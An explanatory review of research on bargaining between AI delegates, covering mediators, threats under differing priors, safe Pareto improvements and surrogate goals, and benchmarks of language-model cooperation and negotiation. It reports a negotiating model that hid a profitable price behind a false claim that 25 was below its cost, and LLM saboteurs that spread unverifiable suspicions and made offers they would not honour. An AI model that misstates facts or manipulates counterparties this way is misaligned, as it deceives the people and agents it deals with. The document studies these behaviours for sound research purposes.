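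Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could follow any of several standards, and these cooperated significantly more than agents fixed on one. But an opponent can exploit this flexibility. If player 2 in Chicken would accept either the sum or the Nash product and player 1 insists on the sum, player 1 gets 4.5 instead of 1.5. *The Danger of Arrogance* (2024) takes a related approach, in which an agent facing an unknown opponent tries different welfare functions (formulas for scoring outcomes) and learns which works best. This requires repeated encounters, so it would not help two agents that meet once.

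Even agents that share a welfare function can fail to coordinate, because several plans may score equally well, as L and S do in the format game. Clifton and Riché encountered such ties in their experiments and added a term to the objective to break them.

### The same dispute over mediators

A mediator can apply a rule and break ties, but the principals must first agree on a mediator. Suppose mediator A picks L three-quarters of the time and mediator B picks S three-quarters of the time. If both principals follow A, principal 1 averages 4.5 and principal 2 averages 3.5. If both follow B, the averages swap. If each follows the mediator it prefers, the formats clash 62.5% of the time and each averages 0.25. The choice of mediator is another Battle of the Sexes, and a third mediator that recommended A or B wouldn't resolve it, because the principals would have to agree on that mediator too.

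With several mediators, as with one, it is also an equilibrium for the agents to ignore all mediation. Promised payments can remove this equilibrium, but rival mediators could promise bonuses for opposite formats. Something outside the immediate dispute has to make one mediator, or one rule, stand out.

Developers could agree before deployment on a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Clifton and Riché argue that agreeing on a welfare function can solve the selection problem even if nobody yet knows what environment the agents will operate in. In a later draft, *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), they add that the developers should also agree on a class of learning algorithms, so that each agent can recognise when the other has stopped pursuing the common objective.

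An early agreement is easier to reach because developers do not yet know which side of a dispute their agents will be on. A developer that expects its agents to play each role in the Chicken game equally often expects an average payoff of 1.75 under the highest-sum rule, 0.75 under the Nash product and 0.25 under the equal-gains rule. Every developer in that position prefers the highest-sum rule, and none has to compare its payoffs with anyone else's. Once the roles are known, however, player 2 prefers the equal-gains rule.

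Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, so they would become impossible if lasting agreements about the world after advanced AI waited until we know more, as many people think they should. The argument is weaker for a developer that already expects to be in the stronger position, and an early agreement may not suit unforeseen circumstances.

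A vote among the agents requires less foresight. They can judge the mediators proposed for a particular game, and with approval voting, as in *CoopEval*, each agent can support several. But with only two principals, a vote may not resolve the disagreement. If principal 1 approves only A and principal 2 approves only B, breaking the tie by coin toss gives each an average payoff of 4, the same as choosing between the formats by a fair coin toss without a vote. In larger groups, a majority can impose its favourite. The agents also still need to accept the voting rule.

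A default standard requires even less, because agents only have to expect one another to use it. "If in doubt, use the format that comes first in the alphabet" would settle the format game on L. Principal 2 would dislike that rule but follow it, since 3 is better than −2. In the June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that developers could put strong norms of impartiality into an auditable model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Other developers could then check the norm before relying on it. But impartiality alone doesn't decide between the sum and the Nash product, so the standard would have to name a specific rule, and whoever wrote it could choose one that favours its own agents.

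### Threats between agents with different priors

Agents that agree on a rule may still disagree about the facts to use in applying it. In particular, agents from different developers may have different priors without knowing it. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and gives the example of a threat that is carried out because the threatener overestimates how seriously the target takes it.

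Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target. If the target refuses, a serious threatener will make the target lose 10 and will lose 2 itself, while a bluffer will do nothing. Only the threatener knows whether it is serious or bluffing.

1. The target compares a certain loss of 4 from giving in with an expected loss of 10q from refusing, where q is the probability it assigns to the threatener being serious. It gives in only if q is above 40%.
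2. The target believes that q is 20%. It expects to lose 2 by refusing, so it will refuse.
3. The threatener is serious but does not know the target's belief. It is 90% confident that the target's q is above 40%, so it expects (0.9 × 4) − (0.1 × 2) = 3.4 from making the threat.
4. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out. The target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

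Both sides acted sensibly given their beliefs. If they had known that they both put q at 20%, a serious threatener would have stayed quiet. If they had known that they both put it at 60%, the target would have paid. Either shared prior prevents the destruction, but 60% gives the threatener a payoff of 4, while 20% protects the target. Agents therefore have conflicting interests over which prior to adopt, just as they do over which equilibrium to play.

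Clifton proposes that agents derive a shared prior from data they have both observed. This would improve on arguing about beliefs directly, since two agents that apply the same statistical method to the same data get the same answer. The developers would only have to agree on the method and the data, ideally before they knew who the answer would favour.

However, the data may not settle the matter. Suppose both agents have seen a record of 100 threats, in which the targets gave in to 90 and refused 10, and the threateners carried out 4 of those 10. If the refusals were random, about 40% of the threateners were serious. But targets may have refused mainly when they suspected a bluff, and nobody tested the other 90 threats. From the record alone, the agents can conclude only that between 4 and 94 of the threateners were serious, a range wide enough to justify either giving in or refusing. The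 statistical method has to make an assumption about the untested threats, and the agents can disagree about that assumption. Clifton pursued such questions in two 2021 working papers listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. One is on arriving at common models in bargaining, and the other is on weak identifiability, the statistical term for this kind of gap in the data.

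The agents also have to act on the prior they agreed to. A target that officially accepts a probability of 50% but privately believes it is 20% still expects to do better by refusing, so a mediator's advice to pay would not be self-enforcing. Developers would need to make their agents use the agreed prior when deciding, and let others verify this.

In the discussion of Clifton's post, one critic objected that developers who could coordinate priors and equilibria exactly would in effect be deploying one agent. The critic thought the underlying problem was that agents don't know their partners, and that designers should look for agents that cope well with unfamiliar ones. Another participant replied that there are good reasons to have many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Developers may also be able to agree on what to do in only a small fraction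 of the situations their agents will meet.

The objection is right about the extreme case, but coordination can be useful without going that far. The principals in the format game could share an estimate of how common strong preferences are while keeping their goals, models and data separate. The critic's advice is still sound for everything they leave out, because agents will keep meeting partners that no agreement covers.

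### Commitment without equilibrium

It might seem that sufficiently capable agents would find an equilibrium by themselves. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, argued in 2026 that agents able to make binding commitments need not reach a Nash equilibrium at all. An example from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, helps to show why. Two principals' assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

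| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code and commit to a choice that depends on it. Player 1 could avoid a clash by inspecting player 2's program before committing to its own. But player 2 may have anticipated this and written a program that insists on slot 2 against anyone who looked first, which leaves player 1 with only 1. If player 1 instead commits to slot 1 without looking, it gets 3 whenever player 2 gives in, so it will prefer not to look if it thinks player 2 will give in with a probability above one in three. If both players reason this way, both insist and both get 0. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player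 would have done better by giving in.

A program that backs down when it detects a clash has the same problem, because the other player can write a program that insists against any program that backs down. Conditional commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent can promise to cooperate if the other does. But DiGiovanni's earlier *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that they don't settle which of several efficient outcomes to aim for.

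DiGiovanni argues that past behaviour may be a poor guide for capable agents trying to predict one another, because the agents have since updated their beliefs about others and the earlier interactions may have had much lower stakes. DiGiovanni also doubts that rational agents can all predict each other by introspection, and thinks it more likely that there are several clusters of rational agents and that introspection works only within a cluster.

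These replies are more convincing for rare, high-stakes disputes than for routine ones, where agents may have thousands of similar cases to learn from. DiGiovanni claims only that the ability to commit does not rule out clashes, not that clashes are inevitable. The obedience condition assumes that players can still choose after hearing the mediator's advice, so it is of little use if they have already committed to incompatible demands.

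### Making disagreement cheaper

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), introduced in a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, reduce the damage when agents fail to agree. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines an SPI as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two parties might bargain exactly as they otherwise would but agree to accept the result of a simulated war in place of a real one, without having to agree on what would be fair.

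In the scheduling game, the players can achieve this with what DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call renegotiation programs. Each player starts with a default program, which might insist on its favourite slot, and wraps it in the following procedure:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
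3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, switch to it. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

If both defaults insist and both programs propose slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults already pick the same slot, nothing changes.

Players might choose not to renegotiate even if everybody does at least as well when all of them do. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will renegotiate if certain conditions hold. The players must know one another's payoffs and submit their programs simultaneously, and the programs must be able to read each other. Each player must also be certain that the others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if renegotiation fails, they will treat its program just as they would have treated the default. A player that expects the same payoff either way must prefer to renegotiate.

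The players could still propose different improvements and end up with the default outcome, which is the equilibrium selection problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program specify a set of acceptable improvements. They prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, players will choose programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling game. The players need not coordinate on a particular improvement beforehand.

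They also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this, because a player that is confident enough will hold out for its ideal outcome. For example, if two agents are dividing a prize of 100 and an efficient division could give either of them nothing, each is guaranteed only 0. This rules out a fight that leaves either agent with a loss, but they may still waste the whole prize.

Changing an agent's goals can also produce an SPI. Suppose the target in the threat example adopts a surrogate goal. It comes to care about a token that its principal does not value, and it gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would to the original threat. If the threatener loses 1.9 by destroying the token, instead of the 2 it would lose by carrying out the original threat, it will prefer to threaten the token. When it misjudges the target's belief, it destroys the token and loses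 1.9, and the principal loses nothing it values.

This works only if the target does not start refusing more often because nothing real is at stake. If it did, the threatener would go back to the original threat. The same problem can arise in the scheduling game. Suppose player 2 would have given in and accepted slot 1. With slot 3 as a fallback, it loses nothing by insisting on slot 2, since it still gets 1 if player 1 insists too. If slot 3 were worth 2 to each player, insisting would be strictly better than giving in. Player 1 would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement, because it would have got 3 without it.

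The agenda describes two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent could meet only the first condition. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. Researchers have not settled which condition other agents would insist on.

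Several of the 2024 paper's assumptions also need more work. According to the agenda, the main argument seems to survive if agents commit at different times, but this has not yet been checked carefully. Agents may be unable to verify how another program would have behaved in other circumstances, and so unable to tell whether it has raised its demands. An agent that stays outside the SPI might bargain harder against those that join. One of the paper's algorithms is also flawed because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which lets a counterpart push harder at little risk. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it.

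Developers could also close off the option by accident. For example, as a precaution they might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could be reached. Agents could also close off the option by making crude commitments too early. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before its other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but is not certain enough to rely on it, and reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to ask AI companies to keep the option open where doing so takes little effort.

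## Testing the protocol with language-model agents

Language models may fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one has been proved to exist. A model may design a poor mediator, refuse to use a good one, or delegate its move only some of the time. *CoopEval* measured how much such failures matter by having six models play social dilemmas under a delegating mediator and several alternatives.

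### Six models and four dilemmas

Two of the games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut at every matching price above 2.

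In the Trust game, player 1 decides whether to invest with player 2, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. If player 1 invests and player 2 shares, each gets 10. Player 2 always earns more by keeping everything, so player 1 does better by not investing, and each ends up with 4.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels to discourage memorised answers. They ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Under mediation, the players propose mediators and vote on them as described earlier, and a random draw breaks ties. They then see the winning mediator's rule and choose whether to delegate to it or act for themselves.

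With contracts, players instead propose payments to or from the other players for each action. They vote in the same way, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see what those partners did recently. In a fuller version, they also see the records of each partner's former partners.

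The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | n/a |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | n/a |
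| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Mediation recovered more than two-thirds of the gains from cooperation.

Contracts lead mediation overall mainly because of the public goods game. Over the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. In the public goods game, one player who doesn't delegate can spoil mediation, and a group of three is more likely than a pair to contain an unreliable player. If the six models are equally common, 44% of pairs and 30% of trios include neither of the two models that delegated least reliably. Contracts also need everyone's consent, but the models signed winning contracts more consistently than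 they delegated to winning mediators.

### Which models delegate

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.868 | 1.055 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.450 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, sometimes recognised that delegating was its dominant choice but still spread its probability over several actions to "stay unpredictable". This lowers its payoff. Suppose the winning mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects for one that delegates alone. If one player always delegates and the other delegates 80% of the time but otherwise cooperates directly, the first averages 2.2 and the second 1.6. That may be why, under mediation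 in this game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08, slightly more than mutual cooperation yields, while GPT-4o averaged 1.31.

A model can score above 1 under contracts because contracts move payoffs from one player to another. The Gemini models benefited from this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous. In the public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 under contracts, with a wide margin of error, which is less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. A principal deciding whether to join a protocol cares about its own delegate's payoff, so the higher average under contracts would matter little to a principal whose delegate lost out. Mediation left every model better off on average than it was with no mechanism.

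The last column of the first table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. The simulation reuses the payoffs already recorded and changes only how common each model is, over 1,000 steps. Mediation's score of 1.000 therefore means that the models still common after selection cooperated fully with one another, not that weak models learned to delegate. Repetition did almost as well by the end of the simulation without any third party, so a mediator seems to add most when the population is mixed. A principal usually faces a mixed population because it can replace its own delegate but not its counterpart's.

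### The mediators that models propose

Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was 80% to 89% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game, and about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these last two games, Qwen3-30B's often failed in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

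One of *CoopEval*'s sample prompts shows how a proposal can fail. It describes a mediator for a two-player game that takes the same action whether one or both players delegate, so it does not penalise a player for staying out.

Even a good mediator cannot make delegating the safest choice in every game. In the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust game, the best reply to a player that stays out depends on what that player does, but this mediator sees only how many players have delegated. A player therefore needs some confidence that the other will delegate too.

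Voting helped because a group needs only one good proposal. In 70% to 90% of cases, at least one proposal won approval from every player, except with mediation in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust game. But these votes were easier than many real ones would be. Each dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome that everybody prefers to defection, so the players mainly had to recognise a sound rule. They did not have to choose between mediators that favour different principals, a choice that can deadlock a vote between two principals.

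The researchers also ran the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. Full cooperation earns 5 points. Models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the social dilemmas. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble under contracts, perhaps because a contract complicates a problem that needs only a shared expectation.

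In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde, one of *CoopEval*'s lead researchers, warns that the benchmark compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The success of mediation and contracts may depend on the proposal and voting stages, and reputation might do better if agents could first agree on a norm for judging one another's records. Tewolde suspects that mediation works well because it is easy to understand. The agent reads a short rule and decides whether to delegate, whereas under reputation it has to interpret a history and guess how its partner will interpret it.

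The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have since been released. The weakest performers under mediation were an old model and a small, cheap one, so newer models would probably delegate more reliably. They may also be better at finding flaws in a mediator that another agent proposed. *CoopEval* did not train or prompt its agents to look for such flaws.

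### A market with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* agrees with *CoopEval* about mediation but not about contracts. Its simulation has three goods and 18 traders, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each trader can make one of the goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. A trader that makes two units and trades them for one unit of each of the other goods nets 4. It can also cheat by accepting a partner's goods and delivering nothing.

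Each condition ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the experimenter added software traders that always cheat, and by round 151 there were 16 of them. The honest traders' average utility, summed over all rounds, was as follows:

| Mechanism | Total utility per honest trader |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
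| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paying to file complaints | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did 29% better than communication alone, and the gap widened as cheaters arrived. Traders used the mediator for 58% of their trades. No one cheated in the other trades, perhaps because traders dealt directly only with partners they already trusted.

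The word "contract" means different things in the two studies. In *CoopEval*, a signed contract changes everybody's payoffs automatically. In the market, traders had to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and either side could break it by paying a penalty of 6. Traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due and made less than a quarter as many trades as with communication alone. This supports Tewolde's warning about comparing whole families of mechanisms.

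The simulation is weaker evidence that agents can design a mediator. The prompt that asked for a design included a sample answer, which was to execute the trade if both sides delegated and cancel it if only one did. A later prompt told traders that delegation was their strongest tool against cheating, so the high uptake that followed is not surprising.

The second phase replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to reduce honest traders' utility. In the most effective of six versions, the saboteurs sent honest traders messages that cited a real past trade and added a suspicion nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also made attractive offers they would not honour. Total utility fell by 13%, from 1,556 to 1,350, and trades between honest agents fell by 29% in the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived.

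The paper concludes that attacks weaken mediation but do not defeat it. However, the first version of the attack raised utility by 14%. The paper suggests that the clumsy saboteurs in that version made the market busier, but each condition had only one run, so differences of this size could also be chance. If so, the 13% loss and mediation's 15% lead over letting traders choose their partners could be chance too. Mediation's lead over communication alone is larger, but that result also needs repeating.

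The saboteurs also had little opportunity to attack the mediator itself. They had instructions to vote for rules that removed the traders' protection, but the traders chose the mediator at the start of the session, 50 rounds before the saboteurs arrived.

### What the mediator knows

The mediators in these two studies needed no private information. Everyone in the dilemmas knew the payoffs, and the market mediator only had to execute trades that the two sides had already described. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studies negotiations in which the two agents' values are private, and varies who learns them.

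Suppose agent A holds three units of X and one of Y, while B holds one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95. B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. Trading A's three X for B's three Y yields the largest total gain, 300, but 270 of that goes to A. If B instead insists on giving only one Y for the three X, its gain rises from 30 to 120. A still gains 80, so it may accept, but the total falls to 200.

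B can tell that A would still profit from the worse deal if it knows A's exact values, but not if it knows only that A prefers Y to X. The experiments showed the same effect. When B had the better opportunity to bargain hard, giving two GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact values instead of rankings increased B's gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum total and reduced A's by 22.5. Offers that increased the proposer's share but reduced the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 followed a similar pattern, but with Claude Sonnet 5, exact values helped both sides.

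Exact values can be given only to a mediator, so that the negotiators cannot use them as leverage. Erdogan and colleagues tested this approach with four models on 30 markets in which B had the better opportunity. In direct negotiation, the two agents exchanged up to eight messages. In the mediated version, a third copy of the same model proposed one trade intended to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it.

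| Information available | Better method |
|---|---|
| Nobody's values beyond what each agent knows of its own | Direct negotiation |
| How each agent ranks the goods | Direct negotiation |
| Both agents' exact values | Mediator |

With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. In direct negotiation, all four models did worse with exact values than with rankings. With less information, negotiators had the advantage of learning from each other's offers, while the mediator had to make its proposal without asking questions. In a separate test on six markets, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains by 31 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by only 3 points when they knew everything.

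Lack of information does not fully explain the mediators' poor results with rankings. In the example above, rankings are enough to find the best trade, because each side prefers what the other has plenty of, and swapping equal numbers of units helps both. The comparison also changed several things, including the decision-maker's goal, its prompt and the number of messages, so it cannot isolate the effect of giving the information to a mediator.

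The experiment also doesn't test whether agents would choose mediation, because they could reject a trade but could not negotiate directly instead. In the example, a mediator that maximises the total gain would propose the three-for-three swap, and B would accept because 30 is better than no trade. But if B expected 120 from bargaining directly, its principal would have no reason to agree to mediation beforehand.

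### A confidential second round

A mediator can also collect the information by interviewing both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with human negotiators and GPT-4.1 as the intermediary. Pairs bargained over the sale of a web domain. Of the 344 people who negotiated, 319 reached a deal and completed the survey. Of these, 168 were in a control group that kept its original agreements.

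In the other group, the intermediary joined only after the pair had struck a deal:

1. It interviewed the buyer and the seller separately about what else mattered to them.
2. It drafted a new agreement from the original deal and both interviews.
3. Each side privately accepted or rejected the draft, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%), only one side accepted in nine, and neither did in one. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and perceived fairness rose by a similar amount. The intermediary kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It improved the deals by adding terms that people had mostly overlooked, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

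Older software for improving settled deals did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which 52 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements tried the software and 21 improved their deal. The software calculated improvements from preferences users entered before negotiating, and users then had to reopen talks with the other side. A language model can collect preferences again after the deal and write the new draft itself.

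Fixing the price first also makes people more willing to share information. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is open, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline and perhaps get a faster transfer. The buyer can reject an unattractive new proposal and keep the original deal, so the second round meets the participation condition by construction.

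However, it does not meet the truthfulness condition. Suppose a faster transfer is worth 200 to the buyer and costs the seller 20. If the intermediary splits the gain according to what each side reports, an honest seller receives 110. A seller that falsely claims a cost of 120 receives 160, and the buyer would still accept because it gains 40. Participants had little to gain from this kind of lie because the intermediary hardly ever changed the price. The researchers had also told them they were not competing with their partner for the bonus. AI delegates that expected a second round could also leave useful terms out of the first deal to sell them later.

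The benefits are also less certain than the acceptance rate suggests, because the experiment measured satisfaction rather than payoffs, and the control group had no comparable conversation after its deal. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the extra attention or from hearing that a proposal is good for both sides.

### Honest reports from language models

Matching markets show more directly whether agents are honest, because participants report their preferences to a central procedure that uses them to assign matches. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such procedures with free negotiation between language-model agents, in settings framed as hiring, high-school admissions and nursery places. The central procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches.

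The best known of them is deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and so on until the applications stop. An applicant cannot do better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. This property, called strategy-proofness, is stronger than the truthfulness condition, which only requires honesty to be best when the others are honest too.

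A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives some applicants places they prefer, but is no longer strategy-proof. Another procedure, top trading cycles, lets participants exchange places in closed loops and is strategy-proof.

Language models reported their preferences honestly much more often than human subjects did under both versions of deferred acceptance. But their honesty did not consistently follow the incentives. Top trading cycles did not always produce more honest reports than the efficiency-adjusted procedure, even though only top trading cycles guarantees that an agent cannot gain by lying. A model may report honestly because it has worked out that honesty is best, or because it tends to answer questions truthfully. It may also misreport by mistake when a procedure is hard to follow.

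Why agents report honestly matters to a designer. If they do so only out of habit, the mediator can get good reports even under a rule that rewards lying, but a principal could break the habit by telling its delegate to exaggerate. Honesty that depends on incentives should survive that instruction as long as the rule is sound.

Models sometimes make false statements when they bargain directly. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that had cost it 22.4. In reasoning the buyer could not see, it noted that an offer of 25 would bring a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, GPT-5.1, concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and offered 26. The seller rejected that too, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this example does not establish an intent to deceive, and one conversation cannot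 show how common such statements are. But a delegate that misstates its costs to a buyer might do the same to a mediator that sets the price.

### Testing for deliberate lies

Most of these designs could not detect a delegate that lies to the mediator for its own gain. *CoopEval* and the market simulation did not have agents report private information, and Erdogan and colleagues gave their mediator the true values. Yang and Nyarko's participants could have misled the intermediary, but the experiment did not measure whether they did. The matching study measured honesty, but two of the procedures discussed here are a weak test of it because they are designed so that agents gain nothing by lying.

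A harder test could use the format game with private preferences to compare the rule that favours strong preferences, which rewards exaggeration, with the same rule plus a fee that removes the incentive to exaggerate. Researchers could run the same models under both rules, with and without an instruction from the principal to get the best possible result. Models that respond to incentives would lie only when there is no fee, while models that are honest by habit would tell the truth under both rules, at least without the instruction.

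The test should also let delegates disobey after they report. Some lies benefit a delegate only if it then disobeys, as in the shared-computer example, so an experiment that tests lying and disobedience separately would miss them. *CoopEval* left out mediators that only recommend moves, because advice alone cannot resolve its social dilemmas, and its software carried out every delegated move automatically. Its high scores for mediation therefore apply to delegates that cannot take their move back.

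## Manipulation by principals, delegates and coalitions

The conditions for a sound protocol treat each player as a single decision-maker that sends one report and acts alone. But a principal with an AI delegate can mislead the delegate or send a different one, word its report to sway a mediator that reads free text, or team up with other players.

### Misleading one's own delegate

The truthfulness condition covers what players tell the mediator. But a principal must first describe itself to its delegate, and it may want to lie to the delegate even if it wants the mediator to learn the truth. In the format game with private preferences, a principal that claims a strong preference pays a fee of 2. Suppose delegates normally pass on the value that their principals state for their favourite format, and the mediator treats 7 or more as strong. One delegate's developer, worried about overclaiming,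 makes it cut every number by a third. If a strong principal honestly states 9, this delegate passes on 6 and the mediator records a weak preference. The principal's expected payoff is then 5.5 instead of 6.5. It can get the 6.5 back by telling its delegate that the format is worth 12, because the delegate then passes on 8.

Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that the most a principal can gain by misleading its delegate equals the delegate's "within-range regret". This is the principal's expected payoff from the best action that any report, true or false, could lead the delegate to take, minus its expected payoff from the action that follows an honest report. In the example, this is 6.5 − 5.5 = 1. Honesty is optimal exactly when the regret is zero, meaning that no other report would lead the delegate to an action that is better for the principal. The result assumes that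 the other delegates' behaviour stays fixed.

A delegate that ignores its principal passes this test because lying to it is pointless, but one that follows instructions exactly can fail. Suppose a delegate in an auction bids whatever its principal says the item is worth. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the principal should be honest. If the winner pays its own bid, the principal can never profit by being honest, so it should understate the value.

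Dube uses the result to show a limit on guardrails, meaning rules that replace some of a delegate's actions with others it could already have taken. A cap on bids is one example. Suppose that, for a principal of a given type, one action a\* is better than everything else the delegate could be led to do without the guardrail. Then no guardrail can have all three of these properties:

- **Binding:** after an honest report, the delegate with the guardrail does something other than a\*.
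- **Truthful:** no false report gets the principal more from that delegate than an honest one.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still leads that delegate to a\*.

If an honest report does not lead to a\* but some other report does, the principal gains by making the other report. Any two of the properties therefore rule out the third.

Suppose an item is worth 200 to the principal, the winner pays its own bid, and the only rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, with an expected gain of 33.3. A soft cap leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and shrinks the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size. If the principal reports its value honestly, the delegate chooses 100, the cap reduces this to 64, and the expected gain falls to 29.0. If the principal claims a value of 380 instead, the delegate chooses 190 and the cap reduces this to 100, the best bid.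 A hard cap at 40 removes the reason to lie, because no report can produce a higher bid, but the expected gain is then only 21.3.

Dube ran this auction with 25 language models from five companies as delegates and item values from 100 to 300. Under the soft cap, a principal would have gained by exaggerating the item's value with every model. For 17 of them, the most profitable claim averaged 1.76 times the true value. Under the hard cap, lying gained nothing with any model. These figures measure what a principal could gain, not whether real principals would find the most profitable lie. Dube also imposed the cap artificially on the models' bids, so the experiment does not show that companies' own safety training creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

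Manipulation would show up as exaggeration by the principals whom the guardrail constrains. In the format game, strong principals would inflate their values while weak ones stayed honest. A designer can also test a delegate directly by giving it many reports on behalf of a principal with known payoffs and checking whether a false report earns the principal more than the true one. Calculating the exact gain from a false report is intractable for a delegate that accepts open-ended prompts, so the designer has to estimate it from samples and repeat the test as the model changes.

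The best way to keep principals honest is to apply the constraint before the delegate optimises, rather than altering its choice afterwards. When Dube gave five models a menu of allowed bids that included the best one, a\*, four picked it, so their principals had no reason to lie. GPT-4o bid too high. Explaining the soft cap's formula to the models worked less well, and only two of the five adjusted for it correctly. If the menu leaves out a\*, honesty is still optimal but the principal loses its best outcome.

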